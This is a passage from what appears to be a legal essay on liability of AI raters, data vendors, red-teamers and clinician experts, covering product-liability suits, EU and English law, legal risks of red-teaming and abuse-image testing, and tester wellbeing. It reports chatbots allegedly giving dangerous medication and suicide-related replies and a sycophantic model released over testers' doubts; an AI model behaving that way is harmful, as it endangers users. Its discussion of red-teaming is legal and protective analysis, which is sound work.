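A rater's employment status matters only once the user has shown that the rater was legally at fault. If no rater was negligent, the employer cannot be liable through an employee, and the user has to prove that the company itself did something wrong or sold a defective product.

If a rater was negligent and the vendor employed her, vicarious liability lets the user recover from the vendor. The rater remains liable, but few lawyers would pursue her when they could collect from her employer. If she does have to pay, section 2802 of California's Labor Code requires her employer to reimburse her for losses she suffers in doing her job, including losses from "obedience to the directions of the employer, even though unlawful", unless she believed at the time that the directions were unlawful. Employees cannot waive this protection.

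English law was once harsher on employees. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), a lorry driver had reversed into his father, who worked for the same company. The company's insurer paid the father and then sued the son in the company's name to recover the money. The House of Lords allowed the claim by three votes to two. Insurers later agreed among themselves not to bring such claims unless there had been collusion or wilful misconduct, and the protection English employees have in practice owes much to that agreement.

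If the rater is a genuine contractor, the vendor is generally liable only for its own mistakes, such as choosing someone unsuitable or giving bad instructions, and she has no right to reimbursement under section 2802. But labeling her a contractor in the contract does not settle the matter. A court that found she was really an employee could hold the vendor liable for her mistakes and require it to reimburse her under section 2802.

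Her contract may increase her liability. Freelance agreements often contain **warranties**, which are promises, for example, that the work is the contractor's own, that it copies nobody else's, and that she did it with professional skill. A rater who pastes in a chatbot's answers after promising not to has broken the contract even if the answers were excellent, and the company does not have to prove that she was careless.

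An **indemnity** goes further, and how far depends on its wording. One that covers losses "from the contractor's breach" makes the contractor pay only if she breaks the contract, but one that covers "any claim arising from the services" could, read literally, make her pay the vendor's legal costs even when she had done nothing wrong. US courts tend to read such clauses narrowly, particularly when a company wants someone else to pay for its own negligence, and California courts can refuse to enforce a one-sided term in a contract that the weaker party had no chance to negotiate.

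No reported decision appears to have enforced a warranty or an indemnity against a rater over something a model did. A company would seldom collect enough from low-paid workers to justify the effort. The contractors whom OpenAI's suppliers caught using AI to train AI lost their work, which is a cheaper sanction than a lawsuit. An indemnity between the vendor and the developer is much more likely to lead to a substantial payment. Even an unenforced clause can give a rater another reason not to admit a mistake, because she may fear having to pay a company's legal bills.

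### Chatbots as products in American courts

A product-liability claim depends on whether the court considers a chatbot a product. The leading American ruling on that point is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had used Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. Center for Humane Technology's *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability* lists the defendants as the company, its co-founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google.

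In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let almost all of the claims proceed. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) describes the ruling as extending courts' reasoning in lawsuits over social media addiction to a chatbot. Those courts considered what a platform's features did to people, not just whether it was labelled a "service". However, Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI chatbot a product* explains that the app counted as a product only for defects in its design, not for defects in the ideas or expressions within it.

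The limit reflects courts' older reluctance to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after eating mushrooms they had picked using an encyclopedia, and a federal appeals court refused to apply product liability to the book's contents. A complaint that one sentence of a chatbot's advice about antidepressants was false looks similar to that case. But if the user complains that the developer trained the chatbot to agree with people, the chatbot looks more like a faulty machine.

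Lawyers therefore have a reason to build their cases around training. How the developer instructed raters, who it chose to rate what, and how much weight it gave their ratings would all be evidence about the design. A rating could help prove that the developer's product was defective without making the rater liable.

*Garcia* also bears on suppliers. Google said it had not created or managed the app, but the judge allowed the claim that it was responsible as the maker of a component. Under the usual American rule, a component maker is liable if the component itself was defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in integrating it and the integration made the product defective. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes the judge's view that Google's alleged "considerable level of involvement" supported the theory that it had substantially participated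 in integrating its models into the app. A data vendor that ships batches to a developer's specification has done much less than Google allegedly did. A vendor that helped design the instructions and the training tasks would be closer to Google's alleged role.

The well-known ruling did not test Garcia's allegations, because at that stage the judge had to assume they were true. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, so no jury or appeals court has examined her theory. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warned that early wins like this might give plaintiffs false hope, although he also thought such suits might overrun the industry. Later suits, including the Wan family's, also make product-liability claims.

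### Labelled data under the European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) defines software as a product, while American courts are still working out whether it is one. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026 (9 December before an official correction in May 2026). Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but a model substantially changed by an update counts as new from the time of the change.

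The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024, pre-publication text) treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers in its recitals, which explain the purpose of the rules. The recitals also exclude information from the rules, including the content of media files and e-books. A developer might use that exclusion to argue that a chatbot's advice is mere content, citing the 2021 *Krone* case. An Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and the EU's top court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. The user would answer that the chatbot is software that produced the advice by running, and that the recitals mention harm that software causes "through its execution". The user seems to have the better argument, but no court has decided the point under the new rules.

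The directive also makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable if the component made the finished product defective. A component is any item, tangible or intangible, or any raw material or related service, that is integrated into a product or connected with it. This definition is broad enough that a data vendor might be liable as a component manufacturer.

Labelled data can be argued to be a component because it is an intangible item, people in the industry call data a raw material, and a manufacturer deliberately uses it to build the product. The opposing argument is that a preference dataset is information and that the finished model does not contain it. Training on the raters' choices changes the model's internal numbers, and the developer could then delete the choices without affecting the model. It is unclear whether the exclusion of information helps the vendor, because it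 concerns what counts as a *product*, and the recitals seem to accept that some components are not products.

Labelling does not fit well under the definition of a **related service**, which is a digital service without which the product could not perform one of its functions. The recitals give the example of a continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system, which can't route drivers around a jam if the data stops. A released chatbot, by contrast, keeps answering after the raters stop working. The directive also excludes services as such, and that exclusion probably covers most labelling done for an hourly wage.

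If a court did treat the data as a component, the vendor would be a more natural manufacturer of it than any of the raters. But the definition of a manufacturer includes individuals, so a self-employed psychiatrist who sold a developer a finished dataset of model answers could be at some risk. Two things would help her:

- She escapes liability if she proves that the defect came from the design of the finished product or from instructions that its manufacturer gave her. This is close to the defence that she only followed the guidelines.
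- The user has to show that the component was defective. That would be difficult when careful experts often disagree about which answer is better.

The rest of the directive gives the user little reason to look for a rater. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the user may only need to show that a defect, or its causal link with the injury, is likely. The recitals give machine learning as an example and say that the user need not explain how the AI system works. A developer cannot reduce what it owes by pointing to a third party's mistake, although a court may reduce the award if the user was at fault. No contract can limit the developer's liability to the user either. The developer can try to recover the money afterwards from other liable businesses, and a component claim against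 a vendor might matter at that stage.

Claims based on fault still depend on each country's law. An AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to prove that a defendant's fault led to an AI system's output, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviews Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal left and the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the AI supply chain. In *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that centrist parties disagree about bringing the rules back. A Green member supports new rules.

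### The English position

England has no equivalent of the new directive. Whittaker explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that the Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability for defective goods, but that a purely software system probably does not count as goods. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, plans to review the Act. For now, someone injured by a chatbot's advice would rely mainly on negligence.

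*Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* is the most thorough account of how that would work. Lavy, Munden and colleagues wrote this legal statement, with Whittaker among those who helped to advise on it, for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which published it in July 2026. The taskforce is a group of judges, barristers and other lawyers led by Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of the country's most senior judges. The statement does not bind courts, but they have cited the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities.

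The statement lists data providers among the participants in an AI supply chain, and a vendor fits that description. According to the statement, contracts will probably allocate most losses between businesses, with negligence as the main basis for claims by people who have no contract. It also says that no one can be vicariously liable for an AI system itself, because a system is not a legal person. Someone could be vicariously liable for a careless rater, but only under the ordinary rules.

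A&O Shearman's *AI liability no regulation no caselaw no problem for English law* reports that the taskforce thinks the developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty of care for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. But Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the taskforce as saying that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harm that an AI causes autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Both views depend on what the developer could foresee. A developer that paid people to compare answers about antidepressants could hardly claim that it did not foresee users asking about them.

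"Insufficiently tested" is an odd reason to excuse a developer, since testing is partly the developer's job. It makes more sense if another company used a general model for a specialised purpose and should have tested it for that purpose. When a developer offers the chatbot directly to the public, there is no other company to do the testing.

The final statement covers causation in more detail than the draft. Courts may ask whether the defendant "materially contributed" to the harm, instead of requiring proof that it would not have happened without the defendant. English courts have required more than a negligible contribution since *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a case about a steelworker who had inhaled harmful dust from two sources. A vendor whose batch supplied most of the medical comparisons might meet that standard, but one annotator almost certainly would not, even though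 the test seems designed for harm with many small causes. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) notes that a company that has to pay can seek a contribution from others who are liable for the same damage, so a developer might pursue a vendor after paying the user.

### Whether developers should answer as professionals

This leaves open how careful a developer has to be. American courts refused to create a tort of computer malpractice in the era of expert systems. In *AI Malpractice*, Choi (2024) asks whether the people who build AI models should now be held to a professional standard of care.

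In practice, ordinary negligence and malpractice differ in who decides what counts as adequate care. In an ordinary negligence case, the jury can find a whole industry's habits unreasonable. In the classic example, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for going to sea without working radios, although most tugs had none. In a malpractice case, the jury compares the defendant's conduct with what competent members of the profession customarily do. This gives professionals room to disagree, but it also protects a bad habit if everyone has it. If most developers let laypeople rate medical answers, a jury could find the practice unreasonable under the ordinary negligence standard, but the malpractice standard could excuse it.

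Choi argues that an occupation deserves the professional standard if its members must rely on subjective judgment, their judgments can do serious harm, and society cannot manage without their work. AI developers meet the second condition and partly meet the first, since Choi finds that they exercise most of their discretion when choosing algorithms, settings and some of the data. On the third, Choi thought in 2024 that society did not yet depend on AI, and therefore favoured strict liability in the near term. Choi would later move to malpractice for matters of judgment and ordinary negligence where experts can agree on a baseline.

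The third condition is now the weakest part of the argument for strict liability, because far more people use AI than in 2024. But the case for deferring to custom is weak too. Developers keep secret much of what they do with ratings, and a court can't easily hold a company to customary practice that nobody outside the industry can observe. A jury could also understand, without much deference to engineers, whether a developer let unqualified people judge medical advice.

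### Laws about the rating work

Even before any harm occurs, the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to manage their training data properly, including how it is annotated and labelled, and to describe their labelling procedures in the system's technical documents. Providers also need a written agreement with any company that supplies services or components for the system, which could include a data vendor. The agreement must cover the information and technical access that company will supply. The Act puts no labelling duty on individual raters.

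The EU originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most of the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone these duties until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. A question about antidepressants does not by itself make a general chatbot high-risk. The chatbot's developer falls under the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025 and require the developer to document where its data came from and how it curated them.

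Where the high-risk rules apply, they could also help an injured person in court. Under the new liability directive, a judge must presume that a product is defective if it did not meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, unless the manufacturer shows otherwise. A provider's poor control of labelling might then count against it even if nobody could trace the bad advice to a particular label.

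China regulates data labelling more directly. Article 8 of its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, requires companies that provide these services to write clear, specific and workable labelling rules, assess the quality of the labels and check samples for accuracy. The companies must also train and supervise their labellers and teach them to respect the law.

In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued a more detailed technical document. Under it, providers should test labellers before they start work and retest them regularly. The same person should not label and review items within one task, and at least one reviewer should approve every label that concerns safety. Providers should also allow enough time for each task. National standards on the same subjects took effect in November 2025. They are formally voluntary, but companies registering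 a chatbot with the authorities have good reason to follow them.

A rater given thirty seconds to judge a long medical answer could cite the Chinese time rule, but the AI Act has nothing so specific. The Chinese rules also require labellers to screen out criticism that the state forbids, a purpose many raters elsewhere would reject. In both systems the legal duty falls on the company. A Chinese labeller who fails the test may lose the right to do the work, but the measures do not impose a fine on her for a bad label.

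### Whom plaintiffs actually sue

The best-known American suits over injuries to chatbot users name companies and, often, the people who run them.

| Case | Harm alleged | Defendants |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia* (2024) | Suicide of a 14-year-old who used Character.AI | Character.AI, its two co-founders, Google |
| *Raine* (2025) | Suicide of a 16-year-old who used ChatGPT | Three OpenAI companies, Sam Altman |
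| Nelson (2026) | Fatal combination of drugs | OpenAI, Sam Altman |
| Wan (2026) | Death after stopping epilepsy medication | OpenAI, Sam Altman |

PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI over teens ChatGPT assisted death* calls *Raine* the first major wrongful-death claim against an AI company for allegedly helping with a suicide. More suits have followed. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three against OpenAI on one day in October. In another suit, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a man says that ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism.

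A suit filed on 12 November 2026 challenges the development of AI models rather than a single injury. *Claims Journal* reported that month that nonprofits including Public Citizen had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco under California's laws against unfair business practices. They asked the court to block further development of the most advanced models.

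None of these suits is reported to name a rater or a data vendor as a defendant, and there is no known case in which a court has held a rater liable for what a model told a user. The individuals named are founders and a chief executive, who have money and the power to change the product. George Cole predicted in 1987 that lawyers would sue everybody involved, but so far this has proved wrong about raters. A plaintiff who wanted to sue a rater would usually need the vendor's records to identify her.

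A rater is more likely to be called as a witness in such a case than to be sued. The user's lawyers would want to know what the instructions said about medicines, how long she had to judge each pair of responses, and whether anyone had warned the managers. Her confidentiality agreement would not normally excuse her from answering a subpoena, although a judge could seal her testimony to protect trade secrets. If she had written to a manager that nobody on the project knew anything about antidepressants, that message might be the lawyers' most valuable evidence.

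## Red-teamers and domain experts

The annotator in the medication task can say that she knew little about antidepressants and that nobody had asked her to look for danger. A red-teamer on the same project cannot say this, because the developer pays her to look for danger by getting the model to write replies that could put someone in hospital. The developer hired a psychiatrist to write the rubric because its own staff could not judge answers about medication, so they may be unable to catch her mistakes.

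Red-teamers and domain experts usually know what their work is for, so they can rarely plead ignorance, which is one of the annotator's better excuses. Red-teamers can also break the law in the course of doing their job well.

### Permission to attack a model

In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer system without authorisation or to exceed the access one has. A red-teamer hired by the developer has authorisation, at least for the systems and methods in her contract. Someone who tests a public chatbot on her own initiative has only the authorisation given by the terms of service, which usually forbid attempts to bypass its safeguards. According to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, the policies for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini forbid such attempts even by researchers assessing threats to US national security.

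Breaking those terms is less likely to be a crime than it once seemed. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a licence-plate database in return for money had not exceeded his authorised access, because his job let him into that database whatever his reason for looking. A tester with an ordinary account could make a similar argument, but the company could still close her account or sue her for breach of contract.

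Copyright law adds another risk, because Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. Security researchers have an exemption, but other good-faith AI research still has no clear protection, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office*. A tester who checks whether a chatbot leaks passwords may be legally safer than one who checks whether it gives women worse medical advice, even if both use the same method. The Justice Department's 2022 policy against charging good-faith researchers also concerns security, and does not stop a company from suing.

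*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) asks developers to close some of these gaps by promising not to suspend people's accounts for good-faith research, and not to sue them for it if they follow the company's vulnerability disclosure policy. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for such a safe harbour in March 2024.

A developer might fear that malicious users would call themselves researchers when caught. The disclosure condition partly addresses this, since the developer can look at what the person did with the result. But the developer also writes the disclosure policy, which gives it some power over its critics. And a developer's promise cannot prevent a prosecutor from bringing charges.

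Most hired red-teamers would never need this safe harbour, but a contractor might if her manager asks her to try the same attack on a competitor's chatbot for comparison. Her client's permission does not cover another company's system, and if she knows the projects only by codename, she may not realise whose system she is testing.

### Images that are illegal to create

A developer's permission does not protect red-teamers where the law forbids the material itself. For example, they can directly test whether an image generator will produce sexual images of children only by trying to make one.

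Several overlapping US federal laws ban child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and some cover images that use a real child's likeness. Traverse Legal's *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?* explains that Section 1466A of the federal criminal code also covers obscene images of wholly invented children. Congress added the obscenity requirement after the Supreme Court struck down a broader ban in 2002. In *United States v. Anderegg*, prosecutors used the section against a man accused of making such images with Stable Diffusion, a widely available image generator. In 2025 the trial judge let the production charge proceed but dismissed a charge of possessing obscene images at home. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) contrasts American and British law for forensic investigators.

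Neither part of that ruling would help a red-teamer, who produces images and does so at work. The section gives a defence to someone who has fewer than three images and promptly destroys or reports them, but the defence applies only to possession, and it suits someone who finds an image by accident better than someone who makes one deliberately.

Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, says in Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that red-teamers work "with one hand tied behind their backs" while offenders do not. Arkansas law has an exception for adversarial testing, but a state cannot protect anyone from federal prosecution. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* asks states for a good-faith safe harbour, which would have the same limit. Pfefferkorn wants Congress to pass a narrow federal safe harbour. According to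 Newser, she argued in a newspaper opinion piece that the government protected security researchers only after serious Russian hacks and should not wait as long this time.

In the UK it is a crime to make or possess sexual images of children, however they are made. A legitimate reason is a defence to possessing or showing such an image, but not to making one. Hanson (2025), a Home Office minister, wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that companies were "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they tested what their models could produce. They could not tell when a safeguard had failed or whether a fix had worked.

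Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* allows the government to give authorised testers a defence. The defence can cover offences including those involving abuse images, extreme pornography, intimate images of adults and written guides to abusing children, so the power is relevant to chatbots as well as image generators. The Home Office's factsheet on the Act says the government could permit organisations to possess models that offenders have adapted to make abuse images, so that the organisations can study what those models can do. Ministers can charge fees for an authorisation, attach conditions to it, and make breaking those conditions a criminal offence.

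The power to make regulations took effect on 29 June 2026, but the government does not appear to have made any yet. Until it does, a tester in Britain who deliberately makes an abuse image has no more protection than before, even if her employer asked her to make it.

The regulations may not help many raters when they arrive. *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, from the government's AI Security Institute, says the government is expected to authorise "a small number of organisations", such as developers and charities. The institute is helping to design the conditions for authorisation. A freelancer who works through a data vendor would need to be sure that her client's authorisation covered her. Others object that the scheme is voluntary. The Decoder's *UK plans pre-release AI testing to prevent child abuse imagery* reports that the children's charity NSPCC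 wants developers to have a duty to test.

Until then, a red-teamer should refuse an instruction to produce such images, and neither her job nor a good motive would excuse her if she complied. A manager who gave the instruction would be more to blame than she would, particularly if he could consult a legal department while she had only a page of guidelines.

### Reporting a finding, and what to do if nobody acts

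A red-teamer's main duty before a model's release is to report what she found clearly enough for someone else to reproduce it. If she got a chatbot to encourage a patient to stop an antidepressant abruptly, she should record the exchange, say how often it happened, and explain why the advice is dangerous, because a vague report would be easy to ignore.

Illegal material needs a different procedure, because keeping a copy as evidence or sending it to a colleague can be an offence. The Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI*, guidance from an industry group, tells teams to stay within the law and set up reporting protocols beforehand. In the United States, online platforms must report apparent child abuse imagery to a national clearinghouse once they know of it. Traverse Legal's *Does My AI Company Have to Report Illegal Content?* warns companies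 that inspect prompts and outputs to work out when this duty applies. The duty falls on the company, and a contractor who comes across such an image would normally stop, tell the person named in the protocol, and leave storage and reporting to people with authority to handle it.

A tester should also limit the spread of legal but dangerous findings. In software security, a researcher usually tells the maker first and publishes after a deadline, often 90 days, to give the maker time to fix the fault. This works less well for AI models because a developer may be unable to remove a weakness completely, and the same method may work on other companies' models. Publishing the method can therefore put many people at risk long after the deadline. A tester can often warn the public just as well by describing the harm and how easily it occurs, without giving the method.

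The Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computer scientists, asks members in its code of ethics to report signs of risk. If their leaders do nothing, as when a developer ignores a red-teamer's finding, it may be necessary under the code to blow the whistle. The association also warns that careless reporting can do harm. The code binds only members, and few freelance red-teamers are likely to have joined, but it is a sensible standard for anyone doing the work.

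How far a tester should go in pursuing a concern depends on how bad the harm would be and how much she can see of the developer's response. If she reports a dangerous reply and hears nothing, she may not know whether the developer fixed it, judged it too rare to matter, or never read the report. She could reasonably ask once more in writing and say what she thinks will happen. If she then learns that the model went on sale with the fault, and the fault could kill someone, going to a regulator becomes easier to justify than staying quiet.

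Her legal protection may not match that duty. The whistleblower protection in California's SB 53 covers a red-teamer on the developer's own staff fairly well, but it doesn't cover a contractor who runs the same tests. It would be unfair to blame a contractor for not taking a risk when the law protects only her salaried colleagues who take it. OpenAI's expert testers did voice their doubts before the company released a sycophantic model in 2025, and the company went ahead anyway.

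### What the work does to testers

Content moderators review what other people have posted, whereas red-teamers have to think of the worst request they can, phrase it as a malicious person would, and keep going until the model complies. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) call this "interactional labor" and argue that it carries its own psychological risks, because taking part in a harmful exchange can hurt people in ways that watching one doesn't.

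Part of their evidence that this can happen even when nobody real gets hurt comes from a virtual reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment. Participants gave electric shocks to a computer-generated learner they knew was not real. They still showed bodily signs of stress, though less when they could only read her answers as text, which is closer to a red-teamer's situation.

Pendse and colleagues cite interviews and press accounts of red-teamers experiencing guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and symptoms of post-traumatic stress. In one interview study, people felt worse about themselves as they got better at the job. The guilt is understandable but mostly misplaced. A red-teamer who writes as a white supremacist so that the developer can stop the model from helping real ones is not to blame for what she writes, as long as the text stays within the project.

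It is unclear how common such harm is. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) found little empirical research on it. Pendse and colleagues rely heavily on comparisons with other jobs, and they acknowledge that the red-teamers in a study by Anthropic felt positively about their tasks. They cite a survey in which 93.1% of 188 content moderators had moderate to severe distress, but this finding may not apply to people who test a chatbot for a few evenings.

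They break red-teaming into four activities and borrow protections from a profession that resembles each one.

| Activity | Similar profession | Protections for red-teamers |
|---|---|---|
| Playing a malicious user | Actors | Separate accounts for testing, steps for leaving the role afterwards, and group discussion of how the work felt |
| Imagining who could get hurt | Therapists | A varied mix of projects |
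| Recording harmful output | War photographers | Personal limits on exposure, preparation beforehand, and support staff who know the job |
| Doing it again | Content moderators | A balance between emotional distance at work and ordinary reactions elsewhere |

None of these measures has a track record with red-teamers yet. Some cost the company nothing, such as advising a tester to imagine putting on a raincoat before she looks at disturbing material. A developer that offered only this kind of help would leave the tester to manage a risk it had created. Paid debriefing time and a limit on consecutive hours would cost the developer money, and a contractor paid by the task is unlikely to get either unless her contract guarantees it. Pendse and colleagues also suggest a cross-company organisation, like the American actors' union, to bargain for debriefing time and health insurance.

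They point out that confidentiality agreements usually cover the faults a tester finds but may not cover how she felt about finding them. Raters may not want to rely on that distinction. The data worker who told her psychotherapist that she worked in a call centre had evidently decided that naming her real job was too risky. A contract clause allowing raters to discuss the work with a therapist would remove the doubt.

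Injured testers may also sue. Facebook agreed in 2020 to pay $52 million to settle claims by American content moderators. In January 2025, contractors sued Scale AI in a federal court in California, alleging that it had exposed them to disturbing material without adequate safeguards. Employees in the US can usually claim workers' compensation without proving that anyone was careless, though many states restrict claims for purely psychological injuries. Independent contractors generally cannot claim it.

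### Whether expertise raises the standard of care

A court applying American negligence law may expect more of a psychiatrist who writes a rubric than of an ordinary careful person, even though she is not treating anyone. People who take on work in their profession must show the skill that its members normally have, and a developer that pays for a psychiatrist's judgment is arguably buying professional work. Even outside professional practice, the third Restatement of Torts treats a person's above-average knowledge as one of the circumstances in deciding whether she took reasonable care. Under that rule, a court would take into account that the psychiatrist knows it is dangerous to stop some antidepressants suddenly.

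The higher standard still allows disagreement. In the 1979 test of MYCIN, specialists often rejected each other's prescriptions, and clinicians today also disagree about chatbot answers.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work by more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners on conversations about psychosis, mania, suicide and emotional reliance on the chatbot. They were drawn from a network of nearly 300 clinicians who had practised in 60 countries. Each did one or more of four jobs: writing ideal responses, analysing the model's responses, rating their safety, and giving general guidance. Psychiatrists and psychologists compared more than 1,800 responses from new and older models and found that the new GPT-5 gave 39 to 52% fewer undesirable responses than GPT-4o.

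The experts agreed on whether a response was desirable 71 to 77% of the time. The contractors who ranked answers for InstructGPT in 2022, most of whom had no clinical training, agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Hiring experts therefore doesn't eliminate disagreement, though clinicians may still be better than laypeople at judging such answers, since the two groups did different tasks.

Chance accounts for some of the clinicians' 71 to 77% agreement. If they called half the responses desirable, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be 0.42 to 0.54. If they called 70% desirable, two clinicians guessing at that rate would agree 58% of the time, and kappa would be 0.31 to 0.45. OpenAI calls the reliability "fair".

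These figures give an individual clinician a partial defence. She has probably not been negligent if she approves a response that a quarter of her colleagues would reject, but she would struggle to find a colleague to defend her if she approved a reply congratulating a patient for stopping medication overnight. The figures are also a reason for developers not to rely on one expert where several would disagree.

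HealthBench, a test of medical answers that OpenAI published in May 2025, gives physicians a more lasting influence. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians to produce 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria for grading the replies. Each criterion adds or subtracts up to 10 points. A grading model checks which criteria a reply meets, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum available.

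Suppose a physician's rubric for replies about stopping an antidepressant gives 10 points for warning about withdrawal, 6 for suggesting a call to the prescriber and 4 for a kind tone, and subtracts 8 for telling the user to stop at once. A kind reply that gives the warning but doesn't suggest calling the prescriber gets 14 out of 20, or 70%. If the physician had not thought of the penalty, a reply that gave the warning but told the user to stop at once could get the same score. A smaller part of HealthBench uses 34 criteria that several physicians agreed on, which reduces the risk that one doctor's oversight decides the grade.

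### Patients they will never meet

A malpractice claim normally requires a relationship between doctor and patient, as Mortimer explained in 1989. Some courts have since allowed claims without one. In *Stanley v. McCarver* (2004), the Supreme Court of Arizona held that a radiologist who read a woman's chest X-ray for her prospective employer could owe her reasonable care, even though he never dealt with her. In *Warren v. Dinter* (2019), a hospital doctor told a nurse practitioner by telephone that a patient did not need admission, and the patient died of an infection three days later. Minnesota's highest court let the claim proceed because the doctor could foresee that the nurse practitioner would rely on his decision. Courts in other states have refused to impose a duty on doctors who gave colleagues informal advice.

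Even the broader decisions involved one real patient, whose condition the doctor was judging at the time. A clinician who rates a chatbot's response is judging a conversation that is already over or was invented. The person who later gets hurt has a different history and reads a different reply. Holding the clinician liable to that person would expose the clinician to claims from any of the chatbot's millions of users, and few courts would want to do that.

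The exception could be a clinician who reviews real conversations soon after they happen. If she sees that an identifiable user is planning suicide and that the developer could still reach him, her position is much closer to the radiologist's. Developers should tell clinicians in advance whether the conversations are live and whom to call, because a clinician who finds out during the task may have only minutes to decide what to do.

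A clinician's moral duty as a rater does not depend so much on meeting the patient. An engineer who designs a bridge owes something to people who will cross it after her death. The clinician should rate honestly, say when a question is outside her field, and object if the rubric rewards something dangerous, but she does not have to follow up with every user.

### Discipline, and the use of experts' names

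Professional regulators can act without an injured patient or a lawsuit. In England, the paediatrician Roy Meadow gave misleading statistical evidence at a mother's murder trial, and the General Medical Council struck him off. In 2006 the Court of Appeal ruled that his errors did not amount to serious professional misconduct, but that the regulator could examine what a doctor said as an expert witness, even though the doctor was not treating anyone in court. For similar reasons, the regulator could be able to examine a doctor's paid ratings for an AI developer.

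The American Psychological Association's ethics code applies to psychologists' professional roles, including programme design and evaluation. They must work within the limits of their competence, so a psychologist with no training in medication should not write a rubric on coming off antidepressants. If an organisation's demands conflict with the code, psychologists must say so and try to resolve the conflict.

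No regulator is known to have disciplined anyone over ratings of a chatbot's answers. A regulator would first have to hear of a case, and patients do not know who rated the answers. A complaint is most likely to come from another rater, who would have to weigh reporting a colleague against a confidentiality agreement. Professional standards therefore guide conscientious clinicians more through their own sense of duty than through the threat of discipline.

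Developers have reason to mention experts, since "170 clinicians" reassures users more than a description of the training method does. OpenAI's account names none of the 170. According to the account, the company defined the problems, wrote the guides to good and bad responses, and changed the model, while experts reviewed the definitions and policies. Because OpenAI is open about its own role, it is hard to call the arrangement responsibility laundering. A user could still take the number to mean that 170 clinicians had approved ChatGPT for people in crisis. The clinicians gave no such approval, and nothing in the account suggests that they could have stopped its release.

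In court, a developer's consultation with experts would be evidence that it took care, particularly if it had followed their advice. The consultation would count against the developer if the experts had warned about the reply that injured the user. The developer's duty does not pass to the experts in either case.

An expert takes on more responsibility when she publicly recommends the product. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California court allowed a woman who had slipped in new shoes to sue the magazine that had given them its Good Housekeeping seal. The magazine had endorsed the shoes for its own profit, so it owed buyers reasonable care in doing so. US advertising rules also require experts who endorse a product to have used their expertise to evaluate it. A psychiatrist who rated 50 replies about medication should therefore not let the developer quote her as saying its chatbot is safe.

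A US Senate bill, S. 2081, would shift responsibility to professionals who use AI products. According to Congress Docket, it would protect developers from liability for errors when a doctor or lawyer uses an AI product to serve a client, provided that the developer publishes and updates certain documents about the product. This would revive something like Frank's 1988 argument about the physician as an intermediary. The bill would not cover a patient who consults a chatbot alone, and it does not address professionals who helped to train an AI product.

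### Secrets in a realistic task

Experts are valuable partly because they know what real work looks like, and vendors want tasks that resemble it. A lawyer can most easily write a realistic contract dispute by drawing on one they remember. In January 2026, *Wired* reported that OpenAI and the vendor Handshake AI had asked contractors to upload actual work from current and past jobs, after removing confidential and personal information themselves.

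That instruction leaves the expert with a difficult decision. Ethical rules require American lawyers to keep nearly all information about representing a client confidential, including much that isn't secret, even after the case ends. A lawyer may discuss a hypothetical only if listeners are not reasonably likely to work out who the client was. Changing the names in a merger agreement is not enough if the price, date and industry identify the companies. A doctor who turns a patient's history into a prompt has a similar problem if the patient has a rare disease and lives in a small town.

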